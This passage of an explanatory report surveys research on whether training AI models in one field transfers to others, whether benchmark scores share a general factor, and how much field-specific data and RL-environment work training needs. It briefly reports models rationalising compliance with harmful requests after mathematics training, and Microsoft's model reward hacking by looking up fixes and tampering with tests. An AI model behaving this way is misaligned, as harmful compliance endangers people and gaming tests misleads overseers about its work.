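### From a command line to a search engine

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba tested whether training on one kind of computer work improves performance on others. They trained models to predict how a computer will respond to an action. For example, if a server never started, a request to it will return nothing, and a program expecting data from it will report a particular error. A model needs some grasp of cause and effect to predict that error.

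In the transfer experiment, a model with 35 billion weights received RL only on predictions of what appears in a *terminal*, a window where people type commands. Another model graded the predictions against what had really happened. The terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 out of 100. Scores also rose in three settings that this training left out:

- Software engineering rose from 52.0 to 63.5.
- Web search rose from 20.2 to 32.0.
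- Calls to outside tools, such as databases, rose from 53.5 to 58.5.

The Qwen team concludes that the model learned general facts about how computers respond, such as how one error leads to another. But part of the improvement may have come from learning what this unusual task required, which would help equally in all four settings. The gains appeared within the first ten training steps, and the model had no earlier training in predicting a computer's responses.

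A second experiment partly answers that doubt. The team trained the same starting model to predict responses, then tested it on other tasks without further training. Its score on a test of terminal work rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. On a test of calling software functions, a kind of data absent from the prediction training, its score rose from 62.3% to 71.3%. The predictions it wrote down while working, about what a command would do, also improved, from 69.9% correct to 78.3%.

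Prediction and action are different skills, so moving from one to the other is more than a change of format. Still, most computer work involves commands, error messages and files, and people who are good at one part of it tend to be useful at the others.

### From mathematics to science and programming

Research on transfer between fields has mostly started from mathematics. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 openly available models that were good at mathematics. Some, but not all, had also improved in other fields. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, models trained with RL usually also improved in other fields, while models trained by imitation often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

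Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that earlier experimenters had stopped training too soon. They took a Qwen model with 14 billion weights that had only been pretrained, and trained it to imitate long worked solutions to 20,480 mathematics problems. After one pass through the examples, mathematics had improved a lot, but other skills had improved little or got worse, as in earlier experiments. Over eight passes, several of the other scores fell at first, then recovered and ended well above where they had started.

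They also trained copies on two other sets of examples. One had the same problems and final solutions without the long reasoning. The other had long reasoning about Countdown and no other mathematics.

| Test (% correct) | Before training | Mathematics, long reasoning | Mathematics, solutions only | Countdown, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.7 | 66.0 | 17.0 | 41.7 |
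| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5 | 55.1 | 40.3 | 43.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 44.1 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 53.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 61.3 |

Training on Countdown teaches almost no mathematics and no science, yet it raised the science score by nearly nine points, about twice the gain from real mathematics problems without the long reasoning. Ren and colleagues infer that the model learned ways of working, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that fails, and that these helped in other fields. A larger Qwen model wrote all of the long reasoning, so the smaller one may have learned a stronger model's general habits rather than anything specific to mathematics. Training on mathematics doesn't guarantee improvement in other fields. When the team used short human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same mathematics problems, the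 programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%.

Transfer also runs from programming to mathematics. Training on about 20,000 programming examples with long reasoning raised the competition mathematics score from 14.7% to 60.3%, close to the 66.0% reached by training on mathematics itself. This was fine-tuning on worked reasoning about code, so it doesn't show whether more programs in the pretraining text help a model reason about other things.

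These results suggest that the slogan "imitation memorises and RL generalises" is too simple. Ren and colleagues found that imitation beat RL on all five of their reasoning tests when both methods used the same model and questions, though they did not equalise the total computing. Imitation failed in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, where the examples came from a model that could barely combine functions. The quality of the reasoning in the examples seems to matter at least as much as the training method.

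After the mathematics training, Ren and colleagues' models also complied with harmful requests much more often, although the training examples had nothing to do with such requests. Before training, 6.3% of the 14-billion-weight model's responses to harmful requests contained an excuse for helping, such as "for educational purposes". After training, 67.3% did, compared with 31.0% for the copy trained on solutions alone. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways round obstacles and treated its own refusal as one of them.

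### Training that stays where it is

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest comparison of fields in *When Domains Interact*. They used RL to train each copy of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 problems from one field, then tested every copy on all four. The logic problems are about an island where some people always tell the truth and the others always lie, and the puzzles come in 36 types.

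| Trained on | Gain in mathematics | Gain in science | Gain in logic | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

*Gains are in percentage points.*

Almost any training improved mathematics, and training on problems about liars helped nearly as much as training on mathematics problems. But only logic training made a model good at logic. That model scored 97.7%, while the copies trained on other skills finished between 26% and 33%. Similarly, only training on puzzles made a model good at puzzles.

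Logic training added 24 points in mathematics, but mathematics training added only 9 in logic. If all four kinds of training strengthened one general reasoning ability, the gains should be more even. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model was pretrained on a lot of mathematics but few puzzles of the other two kinds, so almost any practice at reasoning brought out its mathematical ability. They did not test this explanation.

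The science column shows scores on GPQA, whose questions have four possible answers, so guessing should score about 25%. The model started at around 10%, probably because it was failing to give answers in the required form. The copies trained on mathematics and logic finished at 19.6% and 21.5%, still below guessing, so their gains could come entirely from following the required form more often, with no improvement in science. Ren and colleagues' larger model started at 44.1%, so its rise to 63.3% is much better evidence of improvement in science.

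Yang and colleagues next trained models on one field after another and found that later training could damage earlier skills. They scored these runs separately, and the figures don't match those in the table. A model trained only on science got 38.3% of the science questions right. Further training on mathematics cut this to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. A model trained on mathematics first and then science got 40.8% right.

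The worst order for three fields was science, then mathematics, then logic. That model scored 63.8% in logic, even though it had trained on logic last, compared with 88.1% for a model trained on logic alone. Mixing all three fields from the start gave 95.4% in logic and 40.0% in science, both better than training on the single field, but a slightly lower score in mathematics. So the model seems to have room for all three fields. Much of the damage came from training on them one after another, which a developer can avoid.

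### What pretraining has to supply

Yang and colleagues' guess about pretraining is hard to check on a model someone else trained, because outsiders rarely know what data it was trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own very small models, with 100 million weights, on artificial arithmetic stories. Some stories were about animals in zoos and others about teachers in schools, but the underlying arithmetic was the same.

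In pretraining, the models saw zoo problems of every length, up to 20 operations, but only the simplest school problems, with two operations. The team varied how common these school problems were. Every model then received the same RL, half on zoo problems and half on school problems of all lengths. Models that had seen no school problems in pretraining, or only 0.1%, could not handle them after RL. With 1%, the model learned to solve even the longest ones.

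The model practiced on plenty of school problems during RL in every case, so lack of practice doesn't explain the failures. As in the parity experiments, RL needed some existing ability to strengthen. That ability could be very basic, since two-step school problems prepared the model for twenty-step ones.

The 1% figure probably won't carry over to real models. One per cent of the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla is 14 billion tokens, more than all of Zhang and colleagues' pretraining text. Few specialised fields have that much writing. If the threshold is a fixed number of examples rather than a fixed share of the training text, large models may pass it in far more fields than the percentage suggests. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

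RL also worked best on problems slightly harder than those the model could already solve. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, pretraining covered problems with up to 10 operations. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations helped the model solve problems with 15 to 20, which it had almost never solved before. RL on problems it could already solve only made it more reliable at those, and RL on problems that were far too hard for it helped little.

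Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, looked for the same dependence in real models, under deliberately poor conditions. In one experiment, they used RL to train a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on only eight problems. Its score on a mathematics test rose by 32.1 points when the eight problems were in mathematics and by 32.3 points when they were in science.

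Eight science problems can't teach a model much mathematics, so most or all of the ability must already have been there, and RL made the model use it. A Llama model with twice as many weights gained only 10.8 points from the mathematics problems and 7.3 from the science ones.

Qwen and Llama models differ in many ways besides their pretraining text, so Rahman and colleagues also changed the pretraining directly. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then trained it to imitate worked reasoning on 43,500 mathematics problems, and finally applied RL. This model improved more than any other version, both in mathematics and on a set of hard science problems. Imitating the reasoning without the extra text helped less. When the model was trained on the extra text but imitated only final solutions, RL achieved little except in one of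 the three poor conditions they tried, the one where most of the answers in the training data were wrong.

One explanation fits the experiments fairly well. Pretraining supplies knowledge and basic skills in many fields, and later training teaches a model to use them by writing out, checking and combining steps. The later training can be in almost any field, but it improves performance only in fields where pretraining has already supplied the basics. This explanation fits the Countdown result, in which the same string training doubled one model's score but did nothing for another that lacked the basics. Yuan and colleagues also cite an experiment called Guru, in which fields with more pretraining text gained more from training on other fields.

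This transfer is limited in a way that matters for forecasting. Better RL on mathematics could improve a model's skills in many fields at once, provided that people have written enough about those fields. In a field with little text, the developer would first have to supply what the model would otherwise have learned from text, because RL on mathematics would not supply it.

### How far the results reach

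The models in these transfer experiments had between 100 million and 35 billion weights, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger. Larger models tended to gain more, which gives the recipe argument some support. When Ren and colleagues gave the same mathematics examples to four Qwen models, the smallest, with 1.7 billion weights, gained little or got worse on every test, while the 14-billion-weight model improved on nearly all of them. Weaker models copied the length of the reasoning in the examples but not what made it useful. But size alone isn't enough. A 20-billion-weight model from another family, which was weaker at reasoning to begin with, gained less than one point in competition mathematics from the Countdown examples that had added 27 points to the Qwen model's score.

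Frontier models are large and were trained on a lot of text, so this evidence suggests that training them on one skill should improve others more readily than it did in the experiments. But the gains may be smaller, because many of the most striking results came from models straight out of pretraining, which had never been trained to reason at length or even to present an answer properly. Finished commercial models already have those easy improvements.

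Two results from more advanced models support this. In *ROSS* (2026), the AllSpark Team retrained a 35-billion-weight Qwen model on selected parts of its own earlier attempts at mathematics, and its programming score rose from 41.2 to 44.2. Retraining on programming attempts raised the mathematics score from 74.2 to 75.0. Both gains were modest. The Qwen team also trained models to search the web inside invented worlds with made-up facts, then tested them on real searches. A 35-billion-weight model gained 16 points, and a 397-billion-weight model, which started with twice the score, gained 4.

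So many of these experiments used Qwen models that their results also need caution. Yang and colleagues found that almost any training improved mathematics, but that may depend on how much mathematics Qwen models were trained on beforehand. Training on eight problems about graphs and grids raised a mathematics-specialised Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.0 points, and a similarly sized Llama model's score by 9.1. Developers may also avoid the losses seen when models are trained on one field after another, since they can mix the fields together.

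The similarity of the fields tested limits the evidence more than the size of the models does. The experiments covered mathematics, programming and science, but scored all of them on answers that are plainly right or wrong. Ren and colleagues also used a broad multiple-choice exam that included law, and mathematics training raised the average score from 61.8% to 74.4%. They tried open-ended requests too, graded by another model. On these, the copy trained without long reasoning improved more than the copy trained with it, the reverse of the result in mathematics, so habits that help with competition problems may be less useful for ordinary writing. None of the experiments tested whether mathematics training improves professional work such as drafting contracts, as judged by lawyers.

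## Do a model's skills rise together or unevenly?

Outsiders can compare finished models, though they can't retrain a large commercial model to see how practice at mathematics affected its legal skills. Developers and independent testers publish models' scores on many *benchmarks* (standard sets of questions or tasks). If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, their skills are rising together, as a forecaster would expect from the recipe argument.

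### One score from many

Researchers look for a single number per model that predicts its results on every benchmark. Here are invented scores for four models:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 70 |

The mean on each test is 50. The squared distances of the scores from 50, a measure of how much they vary, add up to 2,000 for each test and 4,000 in total. If someone knew only each model's average and guessed that score for both tests, the guesses would be exactly right for A and B, and off by 10 on all four scores of C and D. The squared errors would add up to 400, so the average accounts for 3,600 of the 4,000, or 90% of the variation. The other 10% comes from C being better at programming and D at mathematics.

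With real data, a computer finds the weighted average that accounts for the most variation, called the *first principal component*. The second component accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. Factor analysis, a related method, considers only the variation that the benchmarks share.

The answer depends heavily on which models are in the table. Without A and B, the average would explain none of the difference between C and D, which both average 70 but are good at different things.

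### How much one factor explains

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared 77 pretrained models on eight benchmarks that covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. In a principal component analysis of the scores, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%. The first component was roughly an average of all the scores, while the second gave most weight to mathematics and programming. Within each family of models, the first component rose steadily with the amount of computing used in training. Ruan and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a series of actions, using only data from models weaker than GPT-3.5.

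Later analyses differ on how much of the variation in models' scores the first component explains. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports about half for benchmarks created since 2023. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, reports 75%. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. In human test scores, the first component, which psychologists call general intelligence, or *g*, usually explains 40 to 60%. By this measure, models' skills are more closely correlated than people's.

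One number per model also predicts individual scores fairly well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each of 179 models a capability C and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty D, and fitted the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a equal to 3, the formula gives them 23% and 88%. On benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average.

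A tougher test is to hold out one benchmark and predict models' scores on it from their scores on the others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) did this with 96 versions of recent models and twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or multi-step use of software tools. A model's average on the other eleven explained 77% of the variation in scores on a held-out work-like benchmark. Using three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%. But the eleven always included the other three work-like benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that academic tests alone would have predicted these scores equally well.

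### Old models and new ones

Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, so a table of scores that covers several years will almost inevitably show one large factor. Epoch AI compared models' rankings across pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two in mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. But Epoch AI warns that some benchmarks include models from 2019 to 2025, and that models released so far apart will rank in much the same order on almost anything.

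Krakauer and Zhu both tried to remove this effect by comparing each model with the score expected for its release date. In Krakauer's analysis, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's, the first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error included no fall at all. A large factor remains in both analyses, so a model that scores higher than expected for its release date in mathematics usually does so in other fields too. This is better evidence of a link between skills than the general rise in scores.

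The link between skills may be getting weaker. On four benchmarks, Krakauer's first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months and 64% among later ones. But the last group has only four models, and a narrow range of ability lowers the share by itself, as removing A and B did in the example.

Epoch AI also found a small second component, barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they did relatively well at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively badly at vision and some mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This pattern fits Anthropic's known emphasis on programming. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models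 still did better at software than expected from their general scores, but that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did almost as well at mathematics as expected.

### Similar growth from different levels

Correlations show whether models rank in the same order in different fields, but not how good they are in each. For that, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses the *time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares nine benchmarks, with these results for the best models of the time:

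- In software, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months.
- In tasks that involve operating websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate.
- Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

If two fields both double every four months and one is 50 times behind, the weaker one needs between five and six doublings, or a little under two years, to reach the other's present level. Computer use was therefore weak but improving at a similar rate. Driving was falling further behind, because it only doubles in the 20 months that a field doubling every four months takes to grow 32-fold. Tesla's software isn't a general language model, though, so its slow progress is better evidence about driving than about the language-model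 recipe.

Small differences between these horizons mean little. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's own tasks, which are mainly software, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. In its comparison, METR also had to estimate many of the human times and had only one benchmark for operating desktop programs from screen images. The measure doesn't work for some tasks. Models answered questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones, so video length was a poor indicator of difficulty.

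METR found no field where progress was clearly levelling off, but it could study only fields with benchmarks. Benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train for, and people may tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, were almost entirely missing from the benchmarks.

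### Physics problems and freelance projects

The unevenness is easiest to see in a single model's results. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, solved 49 of them with access to the web, at an average cost of under $3 each. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of these answers wrong, but then found that the errors were in the experts' own solutions. The one problem it failed, which no other model solved either, was to find an equation that would produce a given curve.

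The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as the professional's. The same model succeeds about 21% of the time, as does Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the physics problems. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its newer Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%.

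A model with a single general ability can still score high on one benchmark and low on another. In Ho and colleagues' formula, this happens when one benchmark is harder than the other. It is more surprising that freelance projects are the harder tasks for AI, since far more people can do them than can solve research problems in physics. A forecaster who ranks tasks by how hard they are for people will therefore often get the order wrong for AI. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance projects, was only 2.5% when the benchmark was introduced, but it has risen about sixteenfold in a year.

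The two benchmarks also test different kinds of work. Each physics problem has an answer that a computer can check, and most require adapting a known technique to a new case. In one problem, the model must redo a published five-dimensional calculation in four dimensions. Two weaker models simply used the five-dimensional formulas. In the other benchmark, a client wants a finished product, and no single number shows whether it is good enough.

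Chandra and colleagues see a similar divide within physics. A physicist first has to choose a theory, ask a worthwhile question and turn it into a calculation, and only that last step produces problems like theirs. In their experience, current agents are poor at switching from a problem that proves too hard to a related one that is easier and just as interesting, and the new problems the agents suggest tend to be about dull details. They say that they have not measured any of this and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

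### Gaps between similar tasks

Scores can also be uneven within a field, which an average hides. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) shows why this unevenness can persist as AI improves. He models tasks as points along a line. The AI has the right answer at some scattered points and has to estimate the answers between them, so its errors are largest in the middle of wide gaps.

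Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, where long spans are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones. Weighted by distance walked, the average span is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Similarly, a user with a random task is more likely to land in a wide gap than the proportion of wide gaps would suggest.

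Scaling up the AI is like adding supports. If the number of supports doubles evenly, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, and the average span the walker experiences falls to 3.4 metres. The walker is much safer but still spends 80% of the time on the longer spans, which are still four times the length of the shorter ones, so reliability is as uneven as before in relative terms.

This is a theoretical model, and its conclusion depends on where the new supports go. If a developer puts one support in the middle of each long span, the spans become 2, 4 and 4 metres, and the experienced average is 3.6 metres. That is nearly as good as doubling the supports everywhere, with half as many new ones. If real AI models become more even, one reason may be that developers have been looking for the models' weak spots and training on those.

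Gaps may also spread from one skill to another. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a network learned to make predictions that required first calculating certain sums. It learned the sums unevenly, which partly explained its failures at prediction. The task was artificial, so the experiment shows only that gaps can spread this way.

### Is GPT-6 Astra generally intelligent?

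When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on it as the model with which artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers and benchmark creators object to this. They think the model's record scores depended on heavily optimised prompts and were not evidence of general intelligence. If people had to tune the prompts separately for each benchmark, some of the model's apparent breadth came from that tuning.

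Other disagreements are about what "general" means. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates generality from level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models could barely write coherently and were still general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, therefore thinks AGI arrived years ago with language models. He argues that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that it makes almost any other task possible, which is close to the argument that one training recipe yields many skills.

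Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, disagrees because of how models learn. He expects a truly intelligent system to be much more compact, to read far less than people do and to learn better from what it reads. Ben Goertzel finds that Astra speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself.

Bach's objection matters more for forecasting than the label does, because a system that needs so much text to learn may do badly in fields with little text.

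### One ability or many budgets

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers pay for all that work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

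Models A to D could have been developed in either of two ways. A company might have improved one shared ability from A to B to C, or it might have run separate mathematics and programming projects and given both more money each year. The average would explain 90% of the variation in either case. Adjusting for release date doesn't show which happened, because a company with more money and better staff than its rivals could release models that are better than usual for their date in every field, without any transfer between fields.

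Benchmark scores can also rise together because the benchmarks test some of the same skills. Nearly all of them require a model to read instructions, follow a set format and keep track of several steps. Krakauer cites a similar argument about human intelligence that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson made in 1916. If two tests each depend equally on eight small, unrelated skills and share six of them, their scores will have a correlation of 6/8, or 0.75, even if no general ability exists. Epoch AI found correlations of about that size. Shared small skills would still help with a new task that used them, but not with one that needed mostly different skills.

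Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked hard on programming and its models became excellent at it without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. In the contingent world, each skill requires its own work, so broad progress could continue for a long time, but only while developers can afford that work. In the deep world, models would improve somewhat in a new field without work aimed at that field.

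To tell the worlds apart, Epoch AI suggests giving models an unusual test that no developer has trained for and checking whether the results correlate with the general score. The models should come from about the same date, because scores rise over time and that alone could produce a correlation. The test should also have little in common with existing ones, because shared small skills could produce one too. But outsiders rarely know a model's training data, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual for it. People also pay more attention to new benchmarks that the best models fail, which could make the general score look less useful than it is.

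The recent improvement in Claude's mathematics would be a good case to study. Better training in other fields could have carried over to mathematics, or Anthropic could have added new mathematics data and RL environments to fix a known weakness. Researchers would need the company's training records to tell which happened.

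## How much domain-specific work does training still need?

The builders of expert systems wrote rules for each field by hand. A sceptic can object that today's developers do much the same work when they collect data and build RL environments for each skill they want to sell. A detailed account of a training run can help test this objection.

In June 2026, Microsoft's AI division published *MAI-Thinking-1*, which describes how the team trained a language model from scratch. The model rivals others of its size in mathematics, science and programming, and scores 97.0% on a 2025 mathematics competition. Many developers train a new model partly on the answers of a stronger one from another company, which makes it hard to see how much work went into the new model's skills. Microsoft AI did not, so its own staff and suppliers had to do that work.

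### Choosing what the model reads

In pretraining, the team used the next-token loss on 30 trillion tokens of human writing and code. The loss was the same for every kind of text, but the team chose how much of each kind to use:

| Kind of text | Available (trillions of tokens) | Used in training (trillions of tokens) | Average number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 2.2 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
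| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| General web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| Other languages | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

*Books and PDFs made up most of the rest.*

Code therefore supplied more than half of the training text. To compare possible mixtures, the team calculated

0.5 × programming + 0.175 × science + 0.175 × mathematics + 0.1 × general knowledge + 0.05 × other languages,

where each term is a model's average loss on test texts from that field, measured against a reference model. The lowest total wins. An improvement in programming counts ten times as much as an equal improvement in other languages, because somebody at Microsoft decided that it should. The team trained several thousand small models on different mixtures to find a good one. Some of the test texts also took expert labour, such as worked solutions to graduate-level problems that Microsoft commissioned.

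Choosing text for a particular field did not always help that field. For an earlier model, the team compared a mixture heavy in code with one heavy in science and mathematics. In small models, the science mixture gave better predictions of scientific text. In much larger models, the code mixture gave better predictions from about halfway through training. The team suspects the cause was two repetitive sources of science text, from which small models learned a lot but large models soon learned nothing new.

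Preparing the text also took some field-specific work. Websites display formulas and code in many different ways, and standard extraction tools often drop them, so engineers wrote special extractors for some sites. *Mid-training* followed, using a further 3.55 trillion tokens from the same collection, about 55% of them code and 35% science and mathematics.

All of this is domain-specific work, but the domains are very broad. The team decided how much mathematics the model should read, but nobody had to write down how to solve an integral. The builder of a medical expert system, by contrast, had to put the medical knowledge into the program explicitly.

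### One algorithm, three specialists

The RL stage also had a general core. The model makes up to 128 attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a score R. Training then strengthens or weakens each attempt according to

A = (R − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and 32 of the 128 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If every attempt has the same score, the model learns nothing from comparing them. The team therefore kept only problems that the model solved between 10% and 80% of the time.

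The same formula works for a chemistry question and a software bug, but somebody has to supply the problem and a way of calculating R. Microsoft AI did much of its model's later training by applying the method to three separate copies. One specialised in science, mathematics and competitive programming, another in software engineering and the use of software tools, and the third in helpfulness and safety. The team then trained a single model to imitate good answers from all three and finished with a short round of RL.

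The amount of human work varied widely between fields. For science and mathematics, the team extracted more than 5 million questions with answers from textbooks, academic papers, forums, competition archives and material from suppliers. Language models did much of the sorting. They found the questions, matched them with answers printed elsewhere in the same book, rewrote multiple-choice questions so that guessing would not work, and flagged answers that looked wrong. Mathematics made up 58.5% of the problems, biology 1.9% and economics 0.7%. Competitive programming needed a separate collection of 160,000 problems, partly bought from suppliers, because ordinary documents rarely include the tests needed to check a program.

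For software engineering, the team started with 102 million public *pull requests*, which are changes that programmers propose to a shared project. It kept 4.87 million that included tests and addressed a reported issue. A language-model agent then tried to rebuild each project as it was before the change and get it running, and succeeded for 2.08 million pull requests. Further checks left 265,617 usable environments from 94,044 projects.

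In each environment, the model has to fix the original problem. The scoring program identifies the tests that failed before the human programmer's change and passed after it, and the model has to make those tests pass without breaking any others. Programmers had already written the code and tests for their own purposes, so this material was almost ready-made, like the text used in pretraining.

To train models to use software tools, Microsoft AI combined human-made environments with more than 150 generated by language models, covering jobs such as travel booking and inventory management. People supplied a description in plain English, and the language models wrote the tools, filled the databases, and produced and checked 130,000 tasks. The models thus did the kind of work that required a specialist when Newell added a subject to the General Problem Solver, though training in a simulated travel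 agency may not prepare a model well for work in a real one.

Training for helpfulness and safety relied much more on direct human judgement. Annotators from several suppliers rated answers, experts wrote complicated instructions, and testers tried to provoke harmful replies. A style guide even covered the use of emojis. The team trained another model to predict the annotators' ratings, so that this model could score far more answers than people had read.

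The claim that hand-engineering has moved from rules to data fits training for helpfulness and safety best. It fits software engineering poorly, because engineers built one pipeline that produced training environments from tens of thousands of projects. The difference depends largely on whether people had already created both problems and ways to check the answers.

### Making and buying RL environments

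Developers often have to build or buy practice material for work such as processing expense claims, because offices don't publish millions of claims with tests for checking the work. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI's newsletter, gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build training environments.

A training environment might be a copy of Airbnb with realistic listings and prices. A task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on certain dates, and a program checks the answer. A copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, such as making a table of revenue by region. When there is no simple check, a language model often grades the attempt against written criteria.

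More than 35 companies sell such environments, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries. Some hire programmers overseas to copy the screens of sites like DoorDash. Older data suppliers, such as Mercor and Surge, can quickly find specialists to write tasks, and AI developers also have their own teams. Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that knowledge of the field and skill at prompting mattered more for writing tasks than expertise in machine learning. Finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was harder, partly because contractors may secretly use a language model to do the work.

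Scoring causes the most trouble because a model can earn a high score without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Microsoft AI caught its model looking up the original fix online, searching a project's stored history for it, and tampering with the tests. The team restricted internet access, deleted the later history, and restored the test files before scoring. These repairs protect every software task of the same kind, but a simulated copy of Excel for training needs different ones.

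Barber and Denain collected these prices:

- A single task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and a rare, complicated one costs $20,000.
- A copy of a website costs about $20,000, but a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.
- Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

Suppose a developer pays $300,000 for a copy of an office program and $1,000 each for 300 tasks, for a total of $600,000. Another 300 tasks in the same environment would cost only $300,000 more.

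Mechanize, a startup that sells environments, argues that developers should pay more per task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, that it writes 500,000 tokens per attempt, and that computing costs $15 per million tokens. Each task then uses $480 of computing per training run, or $2,400 over five runs, and much of that would be wasted if a developer chose a bad task to save a few hundred dollars. The argument is reasonable, but Mechanize would profit if customers accepted it, and $15 was the retail price of a leading model. Mechanize also predicted that developers would turn away from automatically generated tasks, yet Microsoft AI used 130,000 of them the next year.

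Total spending is harder to establish. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. There is no public figure for what it actually spent. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion would be about 2.5% of a year's spending on computing and infrastructure.

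Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of general AI models, and it pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. These figures come from a financial document reported by The Information and summarised in Chinese by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. Mercor also sells ratings and model evaluations, so its revenue doesn't measure spending on training environments. An estimate that the six largest Chinese developers pay American data companies about $500 million a year has the same problem. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that no separate figure for environments exists.

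### Teaching skills in advance or learning on the job

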